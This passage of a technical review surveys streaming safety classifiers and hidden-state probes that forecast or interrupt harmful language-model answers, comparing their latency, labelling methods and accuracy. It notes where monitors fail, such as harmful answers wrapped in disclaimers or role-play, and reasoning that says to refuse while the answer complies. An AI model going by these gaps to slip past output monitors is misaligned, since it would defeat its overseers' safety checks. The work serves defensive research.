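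The final system's refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which classifiers scored real conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or fewer than one in 100 of the escalated exchanges. Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the first paper, but that paper measured a different classifier on a small sample. Compared with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design, the drop is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, and its main advantage over them is that it uses less compute.

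Other developers use similar arrangements. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's system cards from 2025 describe a fast first classifier that looks for sensitive topics, such as biology, and a second one that uses more compute and runs only when needed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system that runs a probe first and calls a language model, instructed to act as a classifier, only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds.

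### Whether the classifier can keep up

A classifier can use little compute on average and still be too slow for a particular stream. Kavumba and colleagues timed their own streaming classifiers, which range from 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, on Nvidia H100 processors. They ran each model 100 times, starting from a 1,024-token text and averaging the time per decision over the next 1,024 tokens. The smallest classifier took 2.4 milliseconds per decision and the largest took 9.5.

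For comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 generator took 9.8 milliseconds per token, and the 70-billion-parameter one took 99.2. Every classifier was faster on average than both generators. If a classifier runs alongside a generator, its decision to stop arrives before the next token is due, although the token that triggered the decision may already be on the screen.

The largest classifier makes a decision only 0.3 milliseconds faster than the smaller generator writes a token, so ordinary variation in timing could let an extra token through. For slower classifiers, Kavumba and colleagues estimate the number of extra tokens by dividing the decision time by the time per token, rounding up and subtracting one. With the smaller generator, a classifier that took 25 milliseconds would let two extra tokens through (25/9.8 is about 2.6, which rounds up to three). But this estimate covers only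 a single decision. If such a classifier scored every token in turn, it would fall further behind as the answer went on, so it would have to score several tokens at once, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

In these timings, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that checked every token used almost as much processor time as a generator of the same size. The 70-billion-parameter generator ran on two processors for 99.2 milliseconds per token, so the same classifier would add only about 5% to the generator's processor time. In a real service, network transfer and queues would add delay, while specialised software could make both models faster.

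### Which developers say they can interrupt an answer

Anthropic says its classifiers can stop an answer midway. Sharma and colleagues write that the system can halt generation as soon as it detects harmful content. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a single flag blocks the rest of the answer, and they describe the system with a probe as the one guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's guidance for developers also covers this kind of interruption, which has a special stop reason.

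OpenAI also runs classifiers around its models. In a September 2026 post on preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI lists three layers of protection: refusals trained into the model, "system level safety classifiers", and offline detection of abuse. It had already added activation classifiers, which read a model's internal states, with GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. These statements don't show that the classifiers can interrupt an answer, since a system-level classifier could instead check the prompt beforehand or the completed answer.

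## What can be forecast from the prompt and the model's internal state

If the prompt alone showed whether the answer would be harmful, an operator could decide before the generator wrote anything. The idea is plausible, because harmful answers mostly follow harmful prompts. Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldHead*, give the counts for WildGuardTrain, a public training set for safety classifiers:

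| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 8,356 | 12,946 | 21,302 |
| Harmless prompt | 27 | 16,647 | 16,674 |

The crude check described earlier, which flags every answer to a harmful prompt, would catch 99.7% of the harmful answers in this set, but 61% of the answers it flagged would be harmless.

Some models refuse harmful prompts far more often than others. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, gave the 550 harmful prompts in the HarmEval test set to two open models with about 8 billion parameters each. Three other models judged the answers, and all three rated 159 of Llama-3.1-8B's answers harmful, but only nine of Qwen3-8B's. A classifier that reads only the prompt gives it the same score whichever model will answer, so its predictions must be badly wrong for at least one of the two.

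The 27 harmful answers to harmless prompts matter because ordinary traffic consists mostly of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the rates in the table hold, a million prompts produce about 390 harmful answers to harmful prompts and about 1,600 to harmless ones. The 1,600 figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 27 cases, some of which may be labelling errors. Even if the true rate were a tenth as high, more than a quarter of the harmful answers would follow prompts that a perfect prompt check lets through.

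### How a probe learns

A probe can tell such generators apart, because it reads their hidden states and not just the prompt. To train one, a developer runs the generator on a set of prompts and saves the hidden state at a fixed point, such as the last token of the prompt. The generator then finishes each answer, and a judge labels it harmful (1) or harmless (0). The simplest probe computes its score in the same way as the final layer of a separate classifier:

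score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w the learned weights, b a constant and σ the function that converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Take an invented hidden state with only two numbers, 2 and −1, weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and b = −0.3. The sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and σ turns it into a score of 0.69. Training adjusts w and b until the scores come as close to the labels as possible. Real hidden states are longer: Mistral-7B, a small open model, has 4,096 numbers at each of its 32 layers.

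The developer also has to choose which layer to probe. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, a paper on keeping models safe during further training, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) found that the most informative layer differs between models, so they combined the scores from several layers. Their probes read the model's internal state before the first token of the answer and reached an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

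That result is weaker evidence about answers than it may seem, because the probe detects what Goel and colleagues call "harmful intent", which is mainly a property of the request. A probe can do well on such a label by recognising harmful prompts. Forecasting the answer requires labels that describe what the generator went on to write.

### Forecasts before the first token

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used labels of that kind. Despite the title, the forecasts come from separate linear probes, which read Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, at the 18th of 32 layers. Each probe makes a forecast only when it is confident enough, and otherwise the generator simply writes its answer. How often a probe was confident varied enormously:

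| Behaviour to forecast | Share of cases with a forecast |
|---|---|
| Refusing a malicious request | 83% |
| Declining an unanswerable question | 44% on one test set, 15% on another |
| Breaking a required data format (JSON) | Over 8% on two test sets, none on a third |
| Giving an answer with low confidence | Typically about 4% |

In a separate experiment, the generator reasoned in writing before labeling a text, and the probe forecast the label. Skipping the reasoning whenever the probe was confident cut computation by 65% on average over 27 datasets and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

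To set the confidence threshold, Ashok and May draw on conformal prediction, a method for bounding a classifier's errors. In its standard form, the method returns a set of possible labels for each case. It guarantees that the set contains the correct label at a chosen rate, say 90%, if new cases resemble those used for calibration.

In their experiments, Ashok and May use a simpler rule. They choose the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the confident forecasts on held-out cases are right. Suppose a threshold of 0.8 yields 400 forecasts, of which 340 are right (85%), and a threshold of 0.9 yields 300, of which 273 are right (91%). The rule therefore selects 0.9, which leaves 100 fewer forecasts. The standard guarantee does not automatically extend to this rule, which measures accuracy only on the cases it selects. Accuracy on new cases was usually close to the target but fell to 84%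 in one of the JSON tests.

Even a firm bound of this type would not limit how many harmful answers a probe misses. If 95% of answers are harmless, a probe that always predicts "harmless" is right 95% of the time but misses every harmful answer.

The probes did little better than chance at forecasting whether the generator would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, probably because the generator's hidden states don't contain the knowledge needed to spot the mistake. Longer answers were also somewhat harder to forecast, although the correlation was weak. Accuracy rose with model size, from the 3-billion to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

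The refusal result is the most relevant to harm and the easiest to overrate. Ashok and May instructed the generator to refuse malicious requests, which made refusal more closely correlated with malicious wording than it would otherwise have been. A probe that only recognised malicious prompts would therefore have done well.

### ForeSight: a forecast after one token

ForeSight waits until the generator has written a single token and then forecasts the verdict on the finished answer. Its hidden states at that point cover the prompt and the first token, but they contain many numbers that have nothing to do with safety. Wang, Wei and colleagues reduce them in four steps:

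1. For each layer, they train a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights toward zero, and keep the numbers with the largest weights.
2. They group the remaining numbers that rise and fall together across the training examples, and replace each group with its average.
3. They multiply each layer's averages by a weight that reflects how well that layer's classifier did on held-out data.
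4. They join the results, 648 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B on HarmEval, and pass them to a small neural network, which outputs the probability of a harmful answer.

The team tested ForeSight on answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to prompts from five safety test sets. ForeSight had the highest F1 in nine of the ten combinations of model and test set. On HarmEval with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 78.5, compared with 65.4 for Qwen3Guard-8B, a separate classifier that, according to the paper, received the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer.

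These scores differ from the F1 defined earlier. They match an average of two F1 values, one for harmful answers and one for harmless ones. Combined with the published accuracies, they point to a test set of 34 harmful and 52 harmless answers, and to the following counts:

| Forecaster | Harmful answers caught (of 34) | Harmless answers flagged (of 52) | Published F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForeSight | 27 | 11 | 78.5 |
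| Mistral-Small-24B | 14 | 1 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 11 | 0 | 65.4 |

ForeSight caught more than twice as many harmful answers as Qwen3Guard, but it also flagged 21% of the harmless ones, while Qwen3Guard flagged none. Much of the difference may therefore come from how readily each system flags answers. Unlike Qwen3Guard, ForeSight was also trained on this generator's answers to prompts from this test set.

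The instructions given to the text classifiers may also have put them at a disadvantage in the comparison. The versions in the paper's appendix tell the classifiers that they will see only the beginning of the answer, without the user's prompt, and that they should choose "harmless" if the beginning is ambiguous. A classifier that follows those instructions will flag few answers as harmful after ten tokens.

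The results for Qwen3-8B on HarmEval are much less informative because the model seldom gave harmful answers. The published figures imply that only one of the 94 answers in the test set was harmful. ForeSight detected it and raised one false alarm, for an F1 of 83.1. Latent Guard, an earlier probe, also detected it but raised two false alarms. Latent Guard's published F1 is 50.0, apparently because the table gives its F1 for harmful answers alone.

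A simpler probe comes close to ForeSight on Llama's HarmEval answers. When Wang, Wei and colleagues skipped ForeSight's first two steps and used the full hidden states, the probe classified 64 of the 86 test answers correctly, compared with 68 for the complete method. Combining layers seems to matter more than those two steps, since a probe on the last layer alone reached an average F1 of 60.9 over the five test sets, compared with 73.1 for ForeSight.

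Forecasts got much worse on unfamiliar prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, ForeSight averaged 59.3 when trained on HarmEval and tested on the other four sets, while the three earlier probe methods scored 40 to 46. A forecaster that never raises an alarm scores 37.7 on HarmEval by the same measure, so 59.3 shows some predictive ability but is far from dependable. The prompts in all five sets come from collections of harmful, toxic or jailbreak requests, so the tests don't measure how often ForeSight would interrupt answers to ordinary questions.

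### Why agreement between judges makes the task easier

Wang, Wei and colleagues kept an answer only if all three judges gave the same verdict. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the hardest cases. Of Llama's 550 HarmEval answers, 269 got no harmful votes, 122 got one or two, and 159 got three. The filter removed the 122 answers with split votes, which were 22% of all answers and 43% of those that at least one judge found harmful.

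Judges may disagree about an answer that gives partial instructions, surrounds them with warnings, or discusses a dangerous subject without quite helping. A forecaster has to deal with such answers in a real product, but the main results don't cover them. In a separate analysis of these answers, the team compared ForeSight's score with the number of judges who voted each answer harmful. The rank correlation averaged 0.34, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in order and 0 none. The score therefore contains a little information about borderline answers.

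An analysis of ForeSight's mistakes on the main test sets supports the same conclusion. ForeSight missed harmful answers that came with disclaimers, and harmful answers to requests disguised as role-play or hypotheticals. Its false alarms often came from dangerous-sounding prompts that the generator answered safely or evasively.

### Harm without harmful words

Many test sets ask for plainly dangerous things. *AERIC* (2026) deals with harm that depends on context, such as a friendly reply that nudges someone toward self-harm or gives unsafe medical advice. Its monitor adds up three linear scores at every token:

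- a hazard score, trained to rise when harmful text is at most 16 tokens away
- a support score, trained to recognise safe and calming replies, which counts against an alarm
- a drift score, trained on safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt, which measures how far the hidden state has moved in an unsafe direction since the end of the prompt

To keep one odd token from triggering an alarm, the monitor smooths the total, giving 30% weight to the newest value and 70% to the running average.

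On DiaSafety, a set of conversations in which harm depends on context, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.714 with Qwen3-8B, against 0.683 for Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a separate streaming classifier. On a set of harmful advice, the figures were 0.858 and 0.822. But both comparisons use the score at the end of the answer, so they measure how well the monitor detects harm in a finished answer. On the advice set, the hazard score, the forward-looking part of the monitor, reached only 0.687 by itself and 0.843 when combined with the support score.

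A second experiment measured how early the monitor and the streaming classifier raised alarms as Qwen3-8B answered 320 harmful requests. Within 64 tokens, the monitor had raised an alarm for 64% of the requests, compared with 11% for the classifier. The monitor had reached 58% within the first eight tokens. Such early alarms are useful in a product, but eight tokens contain little of the answer, so the monitor may be responding largely to the request.

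The experiment can't settle this, because it contained only harmful requests and the generator had instructions not to refuse. It also favoured the monitor, because *AERIC* set the monitor's threshold to allow alarms on up to 10% of safe answers in its calibration data, while the other classifiers used their standard settings. The monitor's clearest advantage is speed. It lengthened response time by 2.3%, compared with 79% for the streaming classifier.

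### Forecasts from the model's reasoning

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested whether a model's chain of thought predicts whether it will comply or refuse, using five open reasoning models and harmful prompts from three test sets. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model answer from that point. They then used a linear probe to predict, from the hidden state at the end of the sentence, whether the answer would be safe, which in practice meant a refusal.

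The text of the reasoning was a poor predictor of the model's answer. In one example, the reasoning includes statements that the request is illegal and that the model should not respond, but the answer still contains the instructions. On 60 test examples, the probe did better than GPT-4.1 and a group of computer science graduate students. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they relied on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

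On the StrongReject test set, with the model s1.1-7B, the probe reached an F1 of 69 for recognising safe answers, compared with 52 for the best text-based method. The probe's lead was smaller for two other models, and for both of them one text-based method scored slightly higher than the probe on a second measure that does not depend on the choice of threshold.

The probe also worked before the reasoning was complete. It could use the model's state after 20 sentences to forecast answers that came up to 50 sentences later. In a product that hides the reasoning, this warns the operator before the user sees any text. But these were open models whose training in mathematics and science had weakened their refusals, so they complied with many requests that a well-protected commercial model would probably refuse.

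### Probes that run throughout the answer

ForeSight makes one forecast and does not update it as the model writes. ShieldHead, Xuan and colleagues' probe, scores each token as the model generates it. It uses the last layer's hidden state to estimate whether the text so far is harmful, and does not try to predict how the answer will end.

ShieldHead's training labels describe whole answers, so it starts by giving every token the label of its answer. A probe trained only on these labels would learn to treat words like "the" and "are" as harmful because they appear in harmful answers, so ShieldHead corrects the labels during training. It keeps a typical hidden state for harmful tokens and another for harmless ones, and gradually shifts each token's label toward the class whose typical state is more like the token's own.

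Xuan and colleagues checked ShieldHead's token scores against human labels on 30 prompts with answers (2,694 tokens). ShieldHead reached an F1 of 84.7, only 6.1 points above what a probe would have scored by flagging every token, because 65% of the tokens counted as harmful. On two test sets of finished answers, ShieldHead averaged 84.3, about level with the best separate classifier (84.1). It needs 0.4 milliseconds per token, while an 8-billion-parameter generator took 48.

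Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, object that researchers usually test such probes on answers that another model or a person wrote. The probed model then only reads the text, and its hidden states may differ from those it has when it writes. They therefore collected 268,000 answers from ten open models and tested each probe on answers from the model it guarded.

Their own probe, Kelp, also keeps a running summary of earlier hidden states. At each token, it combines this summary with the new hidden state, and a learned gate sets how much of the summary to replace. A strong sign of harm can change the summary at once, while an ambiguous word barely affects it. Kelp then projects the latest change slightly forward to detect rising risk a little sooner. It adds less than half a millisecond per token.

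Li, Wu and colleagues count an answer as flagged if any token passes the threshold, as a live system would. They report an average F1 15.6% higher than the best earlier method by this measure. The measure is strict because a single mistake can stop a harmless answer, even if the probe is right about nearly every token.

Kelp's training rule limits how early it can warn. The rule treats the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and assigns the last ten the verdict on the whole answer. In between, it encourages a score that rises once and then stays high. This suits a monitor meant to react when harmful text appears. But if an answer is likely to turn out harmful, the future-risk score is high from the first token, while Kelp's training pushes its own score toward zero there. ForeSight's results suggest that this discards usable information.

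### A choice to comply, or a later turn?

Much of what these probes forecast seems to be whether the generator will comply or refuse. Chan and colleagues use that as their label, as do Ashok and May in their refusal test. ForeSight's label is the harmfulness of the whole answer, but on its test prompts this often matches whether the generator complied or refused.

The first token can influence that choice. In a small experiment on 25 prompts that had led Llama-3.1-8B to harmful answers, Wang, Wei and colleagues redrew the first token when ForeSight's score was high and let the model continue from a lower-risk one. The judges found 17 of the new answers safe. The experiment did not compare this method with redrawing tokens at random, so some of the improvement may be luck. Still, the result fits the finding that the state after the first token supports better forecasts than the state just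 before it. By then the generator has drawn a word such as "I" or "Sure", so the forecast no longer has to cover both.

Predicting that an answer will turn harmful partway through is a different problem from predicting how it will begin, and a probe can score well overall while failing at it completely. Imagine 1,000 answers to harmful prompts, of which 600 are refusals, 380 are harmful from the start, and 20 begin responsibly and turn harmful later, like the poaching answer. A probe that detects only harmful openings flags only the 380 and misses all 20 late turns, yet its recall is 95% and its F1 score is 97%.

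None of these studies reports separate results for answers that become harmful only late. A direct test would take many answers with the same opening, only some of them harmful, and measure how close a probe at the end of that opening comes to the limit that random sampling sets on prediction.

Several experiments also leave out this randomness. Li, Wu and colleagues switched off random sampling when they collected answers, and the timing experiment in *AERIC* always used the most likely token, so each prompt had only one possible answer.

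### Access and retraining

Anthropic can use a probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ because it runs the generator itself. A company that builds a product on another firm's model through an API usually can't read the hidden states, so it has to rely on text classifiers or whatever checks the provider offers.

Probes transfer poorly between models because each weight applies to a particular position in the hidden state, and even a new version of the same model may use those positions differently. Training a probe takes little time and often little data. Xuan and colleagues trained ShieldHead for an 8-billion-parameter model in under an hour on four processors, and Ashok and May often needed fewer than 1,000 examples to train theirs.

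Collecting the examples is harder. The new version may refuse prompts the old one answered, so the developer has to generate and judge new answers, and then set the threshold again. This is more difficult when the generator rarely produces harmful answers to learn from. Qwen3-8B's 550 HarmEval answers contained only nine that all three judges found harmful, and the team had to divide those nine between training and testing.

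## Training a classifier to judge an unfinished answer

The simplest way to judge an unfinished answer from its text is to take a classifier trained on finished answers and run it on each prefix. To measure how much accuracy is lost this way, Li and colleagues trained four classifiers on whole answers, then tested each one on finished answers and again on answers that arrived token by token. They scored the classifiers by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 for harmful answers and the F1 for harmless ones.

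| Classifier | Macro F1, finished answers | Macro F1, prefixes | Harmless answers passed, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (0.4 billion parameters) | 96.4 | 93.2 | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 63.2% |

The largest classifier's performance dropped the most. It still caught 98.4% of the harmful answers, but it let only 63% of the harmless ones through. One reason is that each prefix it checks is another chance for a false alarm.

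The 7-billion-parameter classifier also performed much like the crude check described earlier, which flags every answer to a harmful prompt. On prefixes, the classifier's recall, precision and false alarm rate were 98.4%, 67.9% and 36.8%, each within one percentage point of that check's figures on the full dataset. Li and colleagues do not break down the classifier's errors by type of prompt, so the match may be a coincidence. But we would expect similar figures from a classifier that reacts to a dangerous subject before any refusal or warning has appeared.

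The 14-point drop is probably larger than usual. The other three classifiers lost between 3 and 10 points, and this one was also the weakest of the four on finished answers, so its training may have gone badly. Its best stopping rule was the strictest one that Li and colleagues tried, so an even stricter rule might have recovered part of the loss.

The obvious remedy is to train the classifier on unfinished answers as well. But most training sets have only one label per answer, so the developer first has to decide what score an unfinished answer should get.

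### Four ways to label the same answer

Suppose the training set contains a user's question about how to get into a neighbour's house, with this answer: "Burglary is illegal. However, to enter, force the back window after dark." A judge has marked the finished answer as harmful. Developers have used four kinds of training target for an answer's prefixes. The table shows how each would apply to this example, with invented values in the last column.

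| Last word of the prefix | Final verdict | Start of harm | Single words | Average over continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| illegal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| However | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| to | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| enter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| force | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| back | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| window | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| after | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| dark | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

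Training then adjusts the classifier to bring its scores closer to the targets. The usual measure of the remaining distance is cross-entropy. For a target y and a score p, it is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

When the target is 1, the loss is 0.11 if the classifier gives 0.9 and 3.0 if it gives 0.05. All four methods can use this loss or a similar one, so they differ mainly in what they use as the target y.

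### Copying the final verdict

The simplest method gives every prefix of an answer the same label as the whole answer and averages the cross-entropy loss over all tokens. According to Kavumba and colleagues, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on labels of this kind.

Kavumba and colleagues object that copying the verdict marks openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever they occur in a harmful answer. That is true of a single answer, but training averages over many. In the poaching example, 1,000 answers share a prefix and 50 of them turn out harmful. Copying the verdicts gives that prefix 50 ones and 950 zeros, so the average loss is

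−[0.05 log p + 0.95 log(1 − p)]

This is lowest where 0.05/p = 0.95/(1 − p), so p = 0.05, which is the future-risk score. With enough answers from the generator in use, training a classifier on copied verdicts therefore moves it towards the same forecast as the more elaborate method of averaging over sampled continuations.

Real training sets are far too small to estimate the future-risk score separately for each prefix. After the first few words, almost every prefix occurs only once, and its target is a single 0 or 1. If the true score is 0.05, the typical error of such a target is 0.22, compared with about 0.05 for the average of 16 rollouts. The classifier has to average out this noise across similar prefixes, but a large model may memorise individual answers instead.

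The share of harmful answers in the training data also affects the classifier's scores. If half of the training answers are harmful, an opening that is equally common in both groups gets an average target of 0.5, even if only one live answer in 1,000 with that opening is harmful. The typical error with copied verdicts is therefore a false alarm on a harmless opening that was common among the harmful training answers. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report a related effect in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. Doubling the share of harmless training examples made their classifier for finished texts more permissive about borderline cases.

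### Marking the point where harm begins

Zhao and colleagues label prefixes differently for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of their classifier. They look for the first token at which the text has become unsafe. They label all tokens before it as safe, and give it and all later tokens the label of the whole answer.

Zhao and colleagues find this point in two steps. First, several language models complete each prefix, and the whole-text version of Qwen3Guard classifies the results. A prefix goes on to the second step if at least 85% of its completions are labeled unsafe or "controversial", a middle category for content that some policies would allow. They chose 85% because it agreed well with human labels in a pilot. In the second step, a much larger model checks whether the prefix alone is already unsafe, without predicting how it might continue.

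The second step is needed because a language model may write harmful completions regardless of the last word. In the burglary example, "Burglary is illegal. However, to enter" passes the first step because 90% of its completions are harmful. But those words contain no usable advice, so the label stays at 0 until the word "window".

The procedure therefore computes something close to the future-risk score and then discards most of it. Just before "window", the average over continuations is 0.95, but the training target is 0. A classifier that learns these labels perfectly will flag harm as soon as it appears but won't predict it.

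At each token, Qwen3Guard-Stream outputs a probability for each severity level (safe, controversial or unsafe) and for each category of harm, such as violence. For an answer of T tokens, the loss is

loss = (1/T) Σ (severity loss + category loss)

Each part is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. The category part applies only when the text is unsafe or controversial.

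The weakness of this target is that the label changes abruptly. The prefixes ending in "back" and "window" differ by one word but have opposite labels, and a small error by the larger model moves the point where the label changes. People also find this point hard to locate. Zhao and colleagues report that human annotators seldom agree on labels for individual tokens, so the team used sentence labels to test the classifier's timing.

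They also warn that the streaming version may make more mistakes on phrases that are ambiguous early in an answer, especially in unfamiliar settings. Wang and colleagues offer some evidence. In their tests of sensitive but harmless requests, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly blocked an average of 28.4% of answers, compared with 17.1% for the whole-text version of the same size. But the streaming version also let fewer attacks succeed (17.2% compared with 30.3%). It was stricter overall, so the missing text can explain only part of the difference in wrongly blocked answers. The 8-billion-parameter streaming version wrongly blocked 11.4%.

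*SentGuard* (2026) attributes frequent false alarms and unstable decisions to judging fragments, so it classifies whole sentences instead. Its dataset, StreamSafe, labels each sentence and covers eight categories of harm. A sentence usually makes sense by itself, unlike a single token, but a sentence-level classifier can't judge it until it is complete.

### Labelling single words

Li and colleagues instead labelled individual words. Their dataset, FineHarm, is the set of 29,082 prompts with answers used earlier to define recall and precision. To build it, they took 8,338 harmful and 29,564 harmless answers from an existing dataset, WildGuard. They then generated more answers with an uncensored version of Llama 3.1, judged them by majority vote of three moderation tools, and added 5,726 harmful ones.

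The labels come from three further steps:

1. A language model splits each answer into sentences and marks the harmful ones.
2. Li and colleagues keep a harmful answer only if it has at least one marked sentence, and a harmless answer only if it has none.
3. Within the marked sentences, software identifies the part of speech of each word. Words that carry content, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, get the label "harmful", while words such as "to" and "the" do not.

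In harmful answers to harmful prompts, 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words are labeled harmful. These words are spread roughly evenly throughout the answers, so a classifier can't do well just by learning where harmful words tend to occur.

Li and colleagues also tried two other ways of finding harmful words. In the first, they looked for words to which an uncensored model and a safety-trained model assigned very different probabilities. In the second, they had GPT-4o-mini delete as few words as possible to make the answer harmless. Training on these labels gave macro F1 scores of 89.9 and 92.8, respectively, compared with 97.9 for the part-of-speech method.

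The labels are still crude. In the burglary answer, "back" and "window" count as harmful, although they are ordinary words and the harm lies in the whole sentence. "Enter" also counts as harmful before any advice has appeared, because its label depends on how the sentence ends. A classifier trained on these labels learns to forecast a few words ahead, up to the end of the current sentence. It typically errs by flagging ordinary nouns and verbs near a dangerous subject. Its scores can also jump from one word to the next, so Li and colleagues stop an answer only after several flagged tokens.

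### Training the streaming content monitor

Li and colleagues call their classifier the streaming content monitor. During training, it has two outputs. One scores each token, and the other uses the hidden state at the last token to score the whole answer. The second output only helps with training, and the finished monitor does not use it. The loss has three parts:

loss = α × word loss + (1 − α) × answer loss + β × link loss

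The word loss and the answer loss are ordinary cross-entropies, and α and β set the weights. The link loss connects the two outputs:

link loss = −log(1 − a + a × m)

Here a is the score for the whole answer and m is the highest score of any token. Suppose the whole answer scores 0.9 but the highest token score is only 0.2. The expression in brackets is then 0.28 and the loss is 1.27. If the highest token score rises to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05. The formula encodes the rule that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token.

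The link loss does not encode the reverse rule, that a harmless answer must contain no harmful words. If a is 0, the link loss is 0 however high m is, so only the word labels push token scores down in harmless answers. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the monitor raised frequent false alarms when α was set to 0, which removes the word labels from training. Removing the link loss instead lowered the 7-billion-parameter monitor's recall from 97.2% to 92.4% and raised its precision from 97.1% to 99.0%.

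With all three parts, that monitor reached a macro F1 of 97.5 while reading only prefixes. The classifier of the same size trained on whole answers scored 78.6. The monitor flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 2.8% of harmful ones. On average, it stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens, and it caught more than 80% of them within the first 30%. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words.

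These results show that training on prefixes removes most of the loss on this dataset. Performance on other answers may be much worse, because the second labelling step made the dataset easier. It removed 45% of the harmless answers but only 9% of the harmful ones. The language model had instructions to mark any sentence that was "harmful or sensitive", so many of the discarded answers were probably harmless discussions of sensitive subjects, the kind most likely to cause false alarms.

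The uncensored model creates another shortcut. It wrote about 41% of the harmful answers in the unfiltered collection and none of the harmless ones, so a classifier that recognises that model's style can identify many harmful answers from their first words without predicting their content. Li and colleagues tested the monitor on held-out answers from the same collection, where this shortcut still works.

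The early stops are also weaker evidence of forecasting than they may seem. Harmful words are spread evenly through the answers, so many answers must contain some near the beginning. The monitor can stop those early by detecting harm already there.

### Averaging over sampled endings

StreamGuard, the classifier that Kavumba and colleagues built, learns the future-risk score directly. Its target for a prefix, v, is the average verdict on the 16 rollouts described earlier, with the 8-billion-parameter whole-text Qwen3Guard as the judge. The loss is again cross-entropy, averaged over the N prefixes that have a target:

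loss = −(1/N) Σ [v log p + (1 − v) log(1 − p)]

A target of 0.65 pulls the score towards 0.65. Only the complete answer gets its own verdict of 0 or 1.

This method also labels harmless answers differently from the other three. Suppose the generator had continued the burglary answer with "However, I can help you secure your own home". Copied verdicts, start-of-harm labels and word labels would be 0 throughout. StreamGuard's target after "However" would still be 0.65, because many other continuations from that point are harmful. The classifier learns that the prefix was risky, even though this answer was harmless.

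StreamGuard's errors come from the judge and from the models that write the completions. If those models refuse too often, the targets are too low, and if they comply with everything, even ordinary openings get high targets. Kavumba and colleagues also sample completions only for harmful prompts because, they say, all the harmful answers in their training sets follow such prompts. This is nearly true of WildGuardTrain, one of those sets, but StreamGuard therefore learns very little about harmful answers to harmless prompts.

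Kavumba and colleagues tried several ways of building the targets, starting each time from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They measured timing on 813 harmful answers and counted a warning as on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence. They measured false alarms on XSTest, a set that includes harmless answers worded much like dangerous ones. The output F1 is the average over six sets of answers.

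| Target | On time | Missed | Output F1 | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 verdicts, four models | 92.6% | 4.9% | 81.9 | 4.5% |
| Maximum of the 16 verdicts | 95.1% | 3.8% | 79.0 | 6.8% |
| Minimum of the 16 verdicts | 82.5% | 8.6% | 80.9 | 4.1% |
| Average, completions by Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 4.6% | 80.9 | 5.2% |
| Average, completions by Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 7.8% | 80.4 | 4.4% |

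Taking the maximum produces more timely warnings but also more false alarms, because a single harmful completion sets the target to 1. If the true future-risk score is only 0.05, at least one of 16 completions will be harmful in 56% of cases (1 − 0.95^16), so the classifier learns to give high scores to small risks. An operator might accept this for a narrow subject in which one leaked answer could do great damage, but the average gives a better balance for general use.

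Taking the minimum has the opposite effect. The target is 1 only if all 16 completions are harmful, which happens 19% of the time even when the future-risk score is 0.9. This comes close to labelling the start of harm, since a prefix counts as unsafe only when almost every continuation is harmful. Comparing the minimum with the average is the closest these papers come to a controlled comparison between reacting and forecasting. With the same model and the same completions, the average gave 10 percentage points more warnings on time than the minimum, but also 0.4 points more false alarms. The comparison is imperfect because Zhao and colleagues use an 85% threshold and add a second check.

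The choice of models for the completions matters almost as much. Using only Qwen2.5 7B instead of only Llama 3 8B lowered the share of warnings that came on time by eight percentage points. A developer using this method has to choose models whose completions represent the likely endings, and that choice may affect the classifier more than the details of its training.

The number of labelled prefixes matters much less. A version with targets at only about every eighth token had the same output F1 as the standard version, 81.9, and gave 93.1% of its warnings on time. It needs about an eighth of the sampling that targets at every token would.

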